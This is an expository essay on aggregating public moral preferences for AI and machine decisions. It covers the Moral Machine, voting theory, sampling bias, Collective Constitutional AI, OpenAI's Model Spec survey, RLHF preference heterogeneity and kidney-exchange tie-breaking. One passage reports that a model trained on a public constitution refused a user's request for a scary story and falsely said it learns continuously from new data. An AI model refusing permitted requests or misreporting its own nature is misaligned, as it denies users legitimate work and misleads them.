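Voting rules can disagree about the same set of votes, so the researchers had to decide which one the car should use. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in their model the choice hardly matters. The option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under every voting rule that meets three conditions:

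- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- Moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts that option.

Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and counting first places. The proof relies on a property of the model: if A has a higher average score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule that meets the three conditions therefore gives no reason to choose B over A. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the theorem requires a procedure to work for every possible combination of rankings, and the model allows only combinations with this pattern.

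The guarantee applies to the averaged model, which may differ from the voters' actual preferences. If 60 people favor A by 2 points and 40 favor B by 4, A would win a vote among all 100 by about 59 to 41. But B leads by an average of 0.4 points, so about 66% of the electorate in the averaged model prefers B, and every rule the theorem covers would choose B.

To see how often this happens, the researchers compared the averaged model with the individual models on 3,000 test cases. They drew voters at random, ranked the options with each voter's model, and combined the rankings with the Borda count. The winner matched the averaged model's choice in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little accuracy, at least if the individual models are right.

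The researchers could not check that last condition against the voters' real collective choices, because each visitor saw only a handful of randomly generated dilemmas and nobody knows what all 1.3 million would have chosen in any one of them. Instead, they invented voters with known weights, generated answers from them, and tried to recover the group's choice. They got the right winner 84.3% of the time with 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, and 74.6% of the time with 20 features. The real data had more features and fewer comparisons per voter, but also far more voters to average over. A direct test would put a few hundred fixed dilemmas to a new group of people and check whether the system's choices match the majority's.

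### Why size does not cure self-selection

Such a test would still only show whether the system represented the kind of people who took it. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error in an average when the sample isn't random:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* – *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between what people would answer and whether they take part. In a random sample, participation depends only on chance, so *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N*. This cancels the population size and leaves the usual error of about *σ*/√*n*. When people select themselves, *ρ* can be much larger, and the error grows with the population.

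Suppose the world's roughly five billion adults are evenly split on a dilemma, but people on one side are 1.5 times as likely to visit the website. Then 60% of visitors will be on that side, however many come. With 1.3 million visitors, *ρ* is only about 0.003, but the error is 10 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 25 people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of less than 0.1 points. A larger sample would shrink that margin further and make people more confident in the wrong number.

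In 2021 Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki, Meng and others applied the formula to American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*. Vaccination made a good test because they could check the surveys against the government's count. A survey that recruited people through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points, even after adjustment for age and sex. The researchers calculated that it could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses a week from a carefully recruited panel, was close to the official figure.

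Nobody can calculate *ρ* for the Moral Machine, because there is no official count of what the world's adults think about driverless cars. But we can calculate how unusual the visitors would have to be to produce a given split. If the world were split evenly between sparing the young and sparing the old, people who favor the young would have to be about three times as likely to visit the site to produce a split of 75 to 25. That seems unlikely, especially since every age group in the sample leaned the same way. For a split of 55 to 45, they would have to be only about 1.2 times as likely to visit, which could easily happen.

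The direction of the strongest preferences is therefore probably right for most of the world, but their size is uncertain, and the direction of the weak ones could be wrong. Comparisons between countries may be somewhat safer, because if young educated men were overrepresented everywhere to the same degree, part of the error would cancel. Awad and colleagues note that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the answers reflect something real about each country, but it doesn't show that they match what most people there think. Some countries in the analysis also had barely 100 respondents.

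### Minorities in an average

Even perfectly representative weights might be unfair to minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined the averaging step using a simplified population of two groups, each of whose members all have the same weights. They studied how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

A minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and its share shrinks as its values differ more from everyone else's. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, but only about 13% if they disagree about five-sixths of them.

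The result is worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. When the groups have nearly opposite preferences and are similar in size, there is no stable outcome.

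Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport their preferences, since no car was going to act on their answers. They would have a reason if carmakers adopted the system. If everyone answers honestly, the minority would win no disputes under an ordinary majority vote on each dilemma, so averaging is more generous to them than the method most people consider democratic. Taking the median of each weight also lets the majority win every dispute in this simplified population.

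Picking a person at random and following that person's preferences is the only alternative here that lets a 30% minority get its way in exactly 30% of disputes. It also removes any reason to lie. But Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave too much to chance in life-and-death decisions. People would also have to accept that a car might follow an extremist's values.

### Certain deaths and uncertain ones

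In the Moral Machine, everyone in the car's path dies. Real cars deal mostly with risks. A car might have to choose between a path with a 10% chance of killing a child and one with a 15% chance of killing an adult. The choice depends on whether people consider the child's death more than 1.5 times as bad as the adult's, which can't be inferred from knowing that they would spare the child if one of the two had to die.

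The fitted weights are not a reliable answer to this, because they partly measure how much people agree and how consistently they choose. If 90% of choices favor the child, the formula gives the child a lead of about 1.28 points, whether people think the child's death is slightly worse or ten times worse. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about medical priorities: if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, it doesn't follow that the young patient's treatment is worth nine times as much. They also list as a limitation that the dataset lacks probabilities and degrees of harm.

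The dilemmas do contain some information about the strength of people's preferences, because the groups vary in size. If people are evenly split between sparing one child and sparing two adults, the child counts about twice as much as an adult. A designer could apply that ratio to risks, and treat a 10% chance of killing a child like a 20% chance of killing an adult. This assumes that people care about a risk in proportion to its probability, which the experiments with life-satisfaction gambles give reason to doubt. Asking people directly about risky choices would be better.

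### Whether a preference can make a rule right

These problems all concern how accurately the system measures preferences. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that accurate measurement would not be enough. Facts about what people prefer are descriptive, and descriptive facts alone do not imply that anything ought to happen. Philosophers call inferring an "ought" from such facts the naturalistic fallacy. The fact that most visitors would spare the executive does not imply that the car should, just as the fact that few people are honest does not imply that dishonesty is ethical.

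A designer could add the missing premise that machines ought to reflect people's preferences. Kim and colleagues reject it because people cheat, and whole societies have approved of slavery. They also point out that the Moral Machine did not ask about race. If it had, the results might have included racial bias. The Moral Machine's researchers made an ethical choice by leaving race out, so the results are neither a neutral record of the culture nor an ethical theory. Kim and colleagues would start from principles, such as respect for autonomy, and use surveys only to find the facts needed to apply them. For instance, a principle might forbid overriding what someone has chosen, and a survey could help establish what people choose.

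The argument's logic is correct, but advocates of collective preferences can supply the better premise that people are entitled to a say in rules that put them at risk, at least where ethicists disagree. This is an ethical claim that no survey has to prove. It also doesn't support following a preference that denies other people the same entitlement. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to this position. They present voting as an approximation for cases where nobody can specify the right principles, and they want to add ethical and legal principles to the system over time.

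The results could also be misused as a test of whether machines behave ethically. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni object that philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so a dilemma has no agreed answer for scoring a machine. They suggest asking which values a system follows, and whose they are. On that approach, the makers of a car that matched the Moral Machine data could claim only that it followed the values of the site's visitors.

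### Surveys as material for deliberation

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a way to use the answers without being bound by them. They reject the philosopher John Harris's view that the Moral Machine's work is "useless". They argue that ethical theories also disagree about trolley problems, and that these theories rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, so it would be odd to count those intuitions and ignore everyone else's.

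Letting each owner program their own car wouldn't help either. Savulescu and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. In the same study, people's willingness to buy a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected them and their families, and 19 if it would sacrifice them. If everyone bought the protective car, most people would get roads they had said they didn't want.

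Their method adapts reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit. Before settling on a policy, policymakers first screen the public's answers. They discard preferences that depend on the wording of a question or on prejudice, check that the sample represents the whole population, and give more weight to what people do than to what they say. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support if it fits several theories, and public opinion counts for more where the theories conflict.

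The preference for saving more lives might do well under this method, and the preference for high-status people would probably fail. The preference for the young is harder to judge, because some theories support giving people a chance at a full life and others rule out treating anyone's life as worth less. Savulescu and colleagues would give the public more influence in cases like this. But the Moral Machine's data would need more work first, because the sample doesn't represent the population.

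This method answers Kim and colleagues better than averaging does, because it uses ethical principles openly. But it can't be run as a calculation, because it has no formula for weighing a popular preference against an unpopular theory. Two committees could start with the same survey and write different rules. A car could still follow the finished rules, but it would be harder to claim that the public's preferences determined what the car does.

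### Rules that a society could consent to

Another approach is to stop looking for the single best rule and ask which rules people could accept. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study how to work out collective consent from each voter's ranking of the options and a list of those the voter approves. They propose three reasons to exclude an option:

- Too few people approve of it.
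- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority that agrees in opposing it.
- A clearly better option exists, for example one that everybody approves of.

Requiring majority approval covers only the first reason. For the second, Dong and colleagues adapt an older idea called the veto core. A group of 20% of voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that more than 80% of the options are better. For a group of 40%, the threshold falls to 60%. In their preferred version, the threshold also depends on how many people approve. If 20 voters out of 100 object and the other 80 approve, the objectors must agree that more than 75% of the options are better (1 − 20/80). If only 40 approve, the threshold is 50%. This version guarantees that at least half the voters approve of anything that passes. Adding a test for clearly better options covers the third reason.

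The researchers tried these rules on several datasets, including the Moral Machine. They treated 137 countries as voters and fitted 24 weights to each country's answers. The options were 100 policies, each a list of 24 random numbers between –1 and 1. A country's utility for a policy was the sum of the policy's numbers, each multiplied by the country's corresponding weight. They ran 60 such elections.

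| Rule | Elections in which it passed a policy that most countries disapproved of | Typical approval of the least popular policy passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 of 60 | 52% |
| Original veto core | 60 of 60 | 28% |
| Preferred version | 0 of 60 | 61% |
| Preferred version plus test for better options | 0 of 60 | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of, even though in some of the elections each country approved only its 20 favorite policies out of 100. This agreement fits the 2018 finding that people around the world mostly lean the same way and differ in how strongly.

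Dong and colleagues generated each country's approvals by formula instead of collecting them from people. They either counted the country's top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies as approved, or counted a policy as approved if it matched the country's preference on most of the dilemmas where that preference was strong. The weights also come from the same self-selected visitors, and a country with a few thousand of them counts as much as the United States.

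The random policies also make agreement easier. Their weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so many of the policies penalize things that nearly everyone values, and countries can easily agree that other policies are better. Real proposals for driverless cars would probably all put people before pets but differ on questions such as age or jaywalking. Researchers could write a few dozen such policies, show them to random samples of people in each country, and ask which ones they would accept on their own roads.

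## Public votes on the rules of language models

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged particular accidents, and researchers inferred weights from their choices. People can also vote on written rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about a thousand Americans write rules for a language model and vote on them. They then trained a model on the chosen rules (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

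### Choosing the rules

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. It didn't track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced too many junk answers. Participants therefore probably followed AI more closely than most Americans do.

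Participants voted on Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training could not put into practice, such as a duty to report illegal activity.

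Polis sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude. The cutoff fell at 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets in. One that 95% of group A and 70% of group B support scores 0.67 and stays out, although about 86% of all the voters support it too. (This uses the group sizes in the paper's chart, 708 and 386, which add up to 92 more people than the paper reports elsewhere.)

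*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cutoff is much stricter than a majority, and multiplying the groups' rates of agreement protects the smaller group. But multiplying protects only groups that Polis finds. If a tenth of each of two groups rejects a statement because it would harm them, and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement still becomes a rule.

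Chance also affected which statements were chosen. On average, each statement received at most about 139 votes, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller group. At 85% agreement, 49 votes give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, so many of the statements near the cutoff might have been different with another sample of Americans.

Huang and colleagues found little polarization. They measured it as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, and the median was 0.25, which would fit a statement with 80% in favor and 5% against. This is encouraging, but some statements, such as that AI should be respectful, are easy to agree with. Statements ranking the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, were rejected because they lacked enough support across the two groups. The constitution therefore gives no guidance when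 individual and collective interests conflict, which is the sort of disagreement that advocates of collective preferences had hoped to settle.

The researchers merged overlapping statements and rewrote the rest as 75 instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it described desirable behavior more often than forbidden behavior. The rewriting weakened some rules. A statement that AI should never do something became an instruction to choose the response that does it least, which still selects a response when both do it.

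### What the rules changed

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model does much of the judging of responses. The model answers provocative prompts, criticizes its answers against a principle, and rewrites them. It then produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a scoring model, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Each comparison uses a principle drawn at random, so "least scary" has the same weight as "least likely to threaten humanity." Participants never said how much each rule should count, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

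They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points are calculated from people's choices between two models' answers. A lead of 22 points means that people prefer the leading model's answer about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model was judged less harmful, because the paper calls the same score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table.

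The clearest difference was in social bias. On questions that don't contain enough information to answer, the public model relied on stereotypes less often in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. On political questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, whether liberal or conservative. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often. This result doesn't count against the method, because people who want an impartial chatbot may well get one that doesn't share their opinions. Surveying people about their political opinions, rather than about how a model should handle politics, would have produced a different model.

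Other answers show that a rule people approve can still lead to bad responses. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused, which fits the public principle about being "least scary." The people who voted for that rule may have been thinking of a menacing chatbot rather than a ghost story that a user requested. Another principle favors responses that show learning from mistakes, and the public model answered that it was continuously learning from new data. The standard model correctly answered that its knowledge did not change with experience.

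The study did not directly measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions. A designer could start by showing the scary-story answers to the people who voted for the rule and asking which one they meant.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about answers instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

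To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to it. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

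OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways:

- In an automated process, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's.
- In the other process, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

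The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. But a researcher can't read everything if the survey grows to millions of people.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content," while the new text allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI turned down because of the risk of mass targeting. Many wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on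 safeguards.

OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored messages, because someone who sees one campaign message can't judge how ten million would affect an election. But the participants were only advisers. No aggregation rule determined when their preferences would prevail, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons in a more usable form. They published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants in the 2025 survey had rated these criteria from –10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another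 was to explain the Islamic context.

A response's score is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total, where:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average contributes 12, while one that a single person rates 8 contributes 8. That one person therefore has two-thirds as much influence as 16 people whose ratings are slightly lower. The researchers chose this formula and accept that others may be better.

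The researchers tested the scores by asking 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers averaged people's rankings, the scores matched the group's order in about 75% of comparisons. A shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, did just as well. That makes it convenient for designers, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views of their participants.

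*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, which generates constitutions from people's reasons and values.

### What pooled comparisons hide

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid raters pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers pool these choices and use the same kind of formula as the study of Swiss train travellers to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. Nobody votes on a rule, and the developers may never write down the values behind the scores.

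Suppose users ask a chatbot for feedback on weak short stories. Half the raters always prefer blunt criticism, and the other half always prefer encouragement. The pooled answers split 50–50, so the reward model gives both kinds of response the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent. The chatbot might then give anyone either kind of feedback.

Pooling comparisons across raters can also hide a compromise. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters split evenly on every pair, and B is the natural compromise because nobody ranks it last. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, the raters still split evenly on every pair, but the compromise is A. The pooled comparisons show the same even splits in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them cannot distinguish the two populations. Having each rater rank all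 three responses would reveal the difference.

Collecting several answers per person can also help developers distinguish disagreement from indifference. If one group picks blunt criticism 90% of the time and an equally large group picks it 10% of the time, a person who answers two similar questions will give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If everyone were indifferent and chose at random, this would happen 50% of the time.

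Identifying the groups is harder. Suppose instead that 32% of raters always want blunt criticism, 32% never do, and 36% pick at random. They also repeat their answers 82% of the time. Developers can't distinguish this population from the first until each person answers four questions. About 66% of people then give the same answer every time in the first population, compared with about 69% in the second. If developers know that there are exactly two groups, three answers per person are enough. With *k* groups, they need at least 2*k* – 1 answers per person.

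In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis prove that if each person makes only a limited number of pairwise comparisons, even infinitely many people are not enough to identify the hidden preferences. In their model, rankings of three or more responses are enough. They sort raters into types, train a model for each type, and combine these into one that keeps the worst-off type's loss as small as possible. Also in 2025, Ali Shirali and colleagues found that even minimal information about the raters can improve training.

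The extra data these methods require are easy to collect. Raters usually compare many pairs anyway, so developers mostly need to record which answers came from the same person. OpenAI's participants, for example, ranked four responses to each of several prompts, which produces this kind of data.

### Welfare lost in training

Knowing that a group exists doesn't show how strongly its members feel. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied the resulting distortion (the worst-case ratio of available to achieved welfare) in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people sometimes pick the response they like less:

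probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(–*β*(*U*(A) – *U*(B))))

The number *β* measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. People make fewer mistakes when they care a lot, so the frequency of mistakes is useful evidence of how much they care.

In the earlier example, 51 people valued A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while 49 valued A at 0 and B at 1. If *β* is 10, the 51 pick A only 88% of the time, and the 49 almost never do. A gets about 45% of the answers, so B wins, as it should if the aim is the greatest total welfare. If *β* is 30, the 51 pick A more than 99% of the time. A then gets about 51% of the answers and wins, as it did in the majority vote. When people more reliably choose the option they value more, their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

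Gölz and colleagues prove that for large *β*, no method that uses such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a way of responding that wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative. RLHF and direct preference optimization, a shortcut that skips the separate reward model, both have a distortion of at least about *β*. If these formulas are roughly right at a *β* of 10, the best method guarantees people a fifth of the available welfare, and RLHF guarantees no more than a tenth.

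Developers usually also keep a chatbot close to an earlier version of itself so that its writing doesn't get worse. With this restriction, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with *β* or have no limit, depending on which pairs the raters see. The guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

These are worst cases and don't show how much welfare today's chatbots lose. If developers can compare one person's ratings with another's, they could estimate the loss by asking a sample of raters how much each choice matters to them.

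### Adding or multiplying

Even if developers knew every group and the strength of its preferences, they would have to decide how to combine them. CoVal adds ratings, while group-aware consensus multiplies rates of agreement. The economists' version of multiplication is the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. With group utilities *U*ᵢ and group sizes *b*ᵢ, the two methods choose the option with the highest value of:

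sum = *b*₁*U*₁ + *b*₂*U*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*U*ₙ

product = *U*₁^*b*₁ × *U*₂^*b*₂ × … × *U*ₙ^*b*ₙ

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which method people find more reasonable. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three groups differently. In one example, the groups were the same size and each proposal lowered the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

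| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The groups are the same size, so each counts as 1 in the table. The sum is highest for the second proposal, which saves the most money overall but gives group A almost nothing. The product is highest for the third, because one very small number makes the whole product small.

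Other scenarios used days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life instead of dollars. The researchers generated scenarios systematically to avoid relying on a few cases chosen to suit one theory. They recruited American adults online and asked them for the "best compromise." Some participants saw bar charts that showed the sum as an area, some saw boxes that showed the product as a volume, some saw both, and some saw only the numbers.

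In scenarios where the two methods gave different answers, participants who saw charts chose the product's answer 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the charts, and the sum's answer 11% to 18% of the time. Participants without charts chose the product's answer 54% of the time, the sum's answer 17% of the time, and a proposal that was neither method's answer 29% of the time. They seem to have found the task hard. Even when both methods gave the same answer, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

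Participants also preferred the product's result to the results of a rule that considers only the worst-off group and of sums with a penalty for inequality. So they were not simply choosing the most equal option.

It is less clear that participants were rejecting the sum of utilities. The numbers in the scenarios were dollars, days, minutes and years, and participants may have thought that the first $50 off a medical bill helps people more than the next $50. Someone who thinks this could choose the third proposal because it has the highest sum of utilities. Maximizing the product of the numbers gives the same answer as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for a proposal that gave every group something. A question about the best policy might have produced more support for the sum.

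The choice of method rarely matters in existing data. Moore and colleagues found that the two methods disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. When outcomes were drawn at random, the methods disagreed about 17% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the numbers used. Even at a rate of 1%, a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day would encounter many cases where the methods disagree.

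With multiplication, nobody has to decide whether a unit on Ana's scale equals a unit on Ben's. If the numbers for one group double, every option's product doubles and the winner stays the same. But the product needs a zero point for each group, and changing it can change the winner. Suppose every group in the example already had a saving of $50, and the designers counted that too. The second proposal would then score 51 × 151 × 151 = 1,162,851 and the third 101³ = 1,030,301, so the second proposal would win, as it does with the sum. For a chatbot's rules, the designers would have to choose before multiplying whether zero means the current rule, no rule at all, or the worst rule anyone has proposed.

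## Answers and preferences that change over time

Most people in these surveys answered each question once, but a machine may act on their answers for years. If someone would answer differently next month, she may be wavering on a hard question while her views stay the same, she may have changed her mind (*preference change* in the strict sense), or the machine may have changed what she wants. Researchers can deal with wavering by repeating the question, and with a change of mind by repeating the survey. Neither helps much when the machine causes the change, because a new survey would then measure the machine's influence.

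### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney often has a relative who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap. For example, Ana's husband might give a kidney to Ben, and Ben's sister might give one to Ana. When many pairs take part, a computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. If several sets tie, the choice among them depends on details of the software.

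In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public preferences to break these ties. They first asked 100 people online which features of a patient a policy should and shouldn't take into account. Age got 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, although the instructions had used age as an example. Behavior that affects health got 53 mentions in favor, general health 44, and having dependents 18.

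The researchers kept the top three features and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 comparisons. The researchers then fitted a score for each kind of patient, using the same kind of formula as the study of Swiss train travellers. Here a patient's chance of being chosen over another is their score divided by the sum of the two scores.

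A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission got 0.24, so the formula predicts that people would choose the healthy patient about 81% of the time (1 / 1.24). A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank got 0.07, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003.

The program runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants, and the second picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach that number. The program never reduces the number of transplants to help a favored patient, because the participants had never compared, say, two young patients with three old ones.

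In simulations of five years of matching, the program found a kidney for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched the most favored kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favored. Almost all of this effect was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 hardly changed the results, so the program needed little more than the ranking. If it could trade one patient's transplant for two others, the sizes of the scores would matter much more.

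Freedman and colleagues wouldn't use these weights in a real exchange without involving patients, doctors and other stakeholders. Their participants also gave each judgement only once, so nobody knew whether they would have answered the same way a second time.

### The same question twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral preferences change over time. They asked people to make 60 comparisons between kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analyzed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

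In one of the hard cases in the second study, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, and another who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient in 52.9% of answers. When asked about the case repeatedly, the average participant gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time.

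Across both studies, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time in the four cases that divided people. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%.) In the easy cases, they did so 1% of the time or less. Only five of the 52 people in the second study always gave the same answer to each of the six repeated cases.

People seem to have given inconsistent answers because the choices were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant put on each feature, and found that people wavered more between patients whose total scores were close. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that broke their own pattern, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case above.

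In the care-robot example, a person's answers reveal most about how much weight she gives to safety when a case lies close to the point where she would switch her choice. She is also most likely to change those answers later, which makes the weight harder to estimate.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Wavering also limits how well any model can do. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability *s* and otherwise gives the other one at random. Then:

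highest possible accuracy = *s*

chance that two of her answers agree = *s*² + (1 – *s*)²

If *s* is 0.86, a perfect model of her views would predict 86% of her answers. Her own answers to the same questions a week earlier would predict only 76%. The true ceiling is a little lower than the measured consistency, because the measure counts whichever answer came up more often. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would look 59% consistent on average, rather than 50%.

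The models in the two studies predicted 91% and 89% of individual participants' answers. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports about 90% for the best standard models on two kidney datasets. The models probably miss some of the remaining 10% because participants waver in ways no model could predict. These averages also include many easy comparisons, while a hospital would most want guidance on the hard ones, where the highest possible accuracy is lower.

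Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers per session. But models of an invented respondent who always followed fixed rules agreed 88% of the time, so the rest of the disagreement probably reflects real inconsistency.

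When answers are combined into a collective preference, some of the wavering cancels out. Suppose 54 people out of 100 favor patient A, 46 favor B, and everybody gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. On average A gets 52.9% of the answers, so wavering narrows the majority but doesn't reverse it. The result can be wrong if one side wavers more. If A's supporters are 80% consistent and B's are 95% consistent, A gets only 45.5% of the answers and loses. Researchers who ask each person only once can't detect this error.

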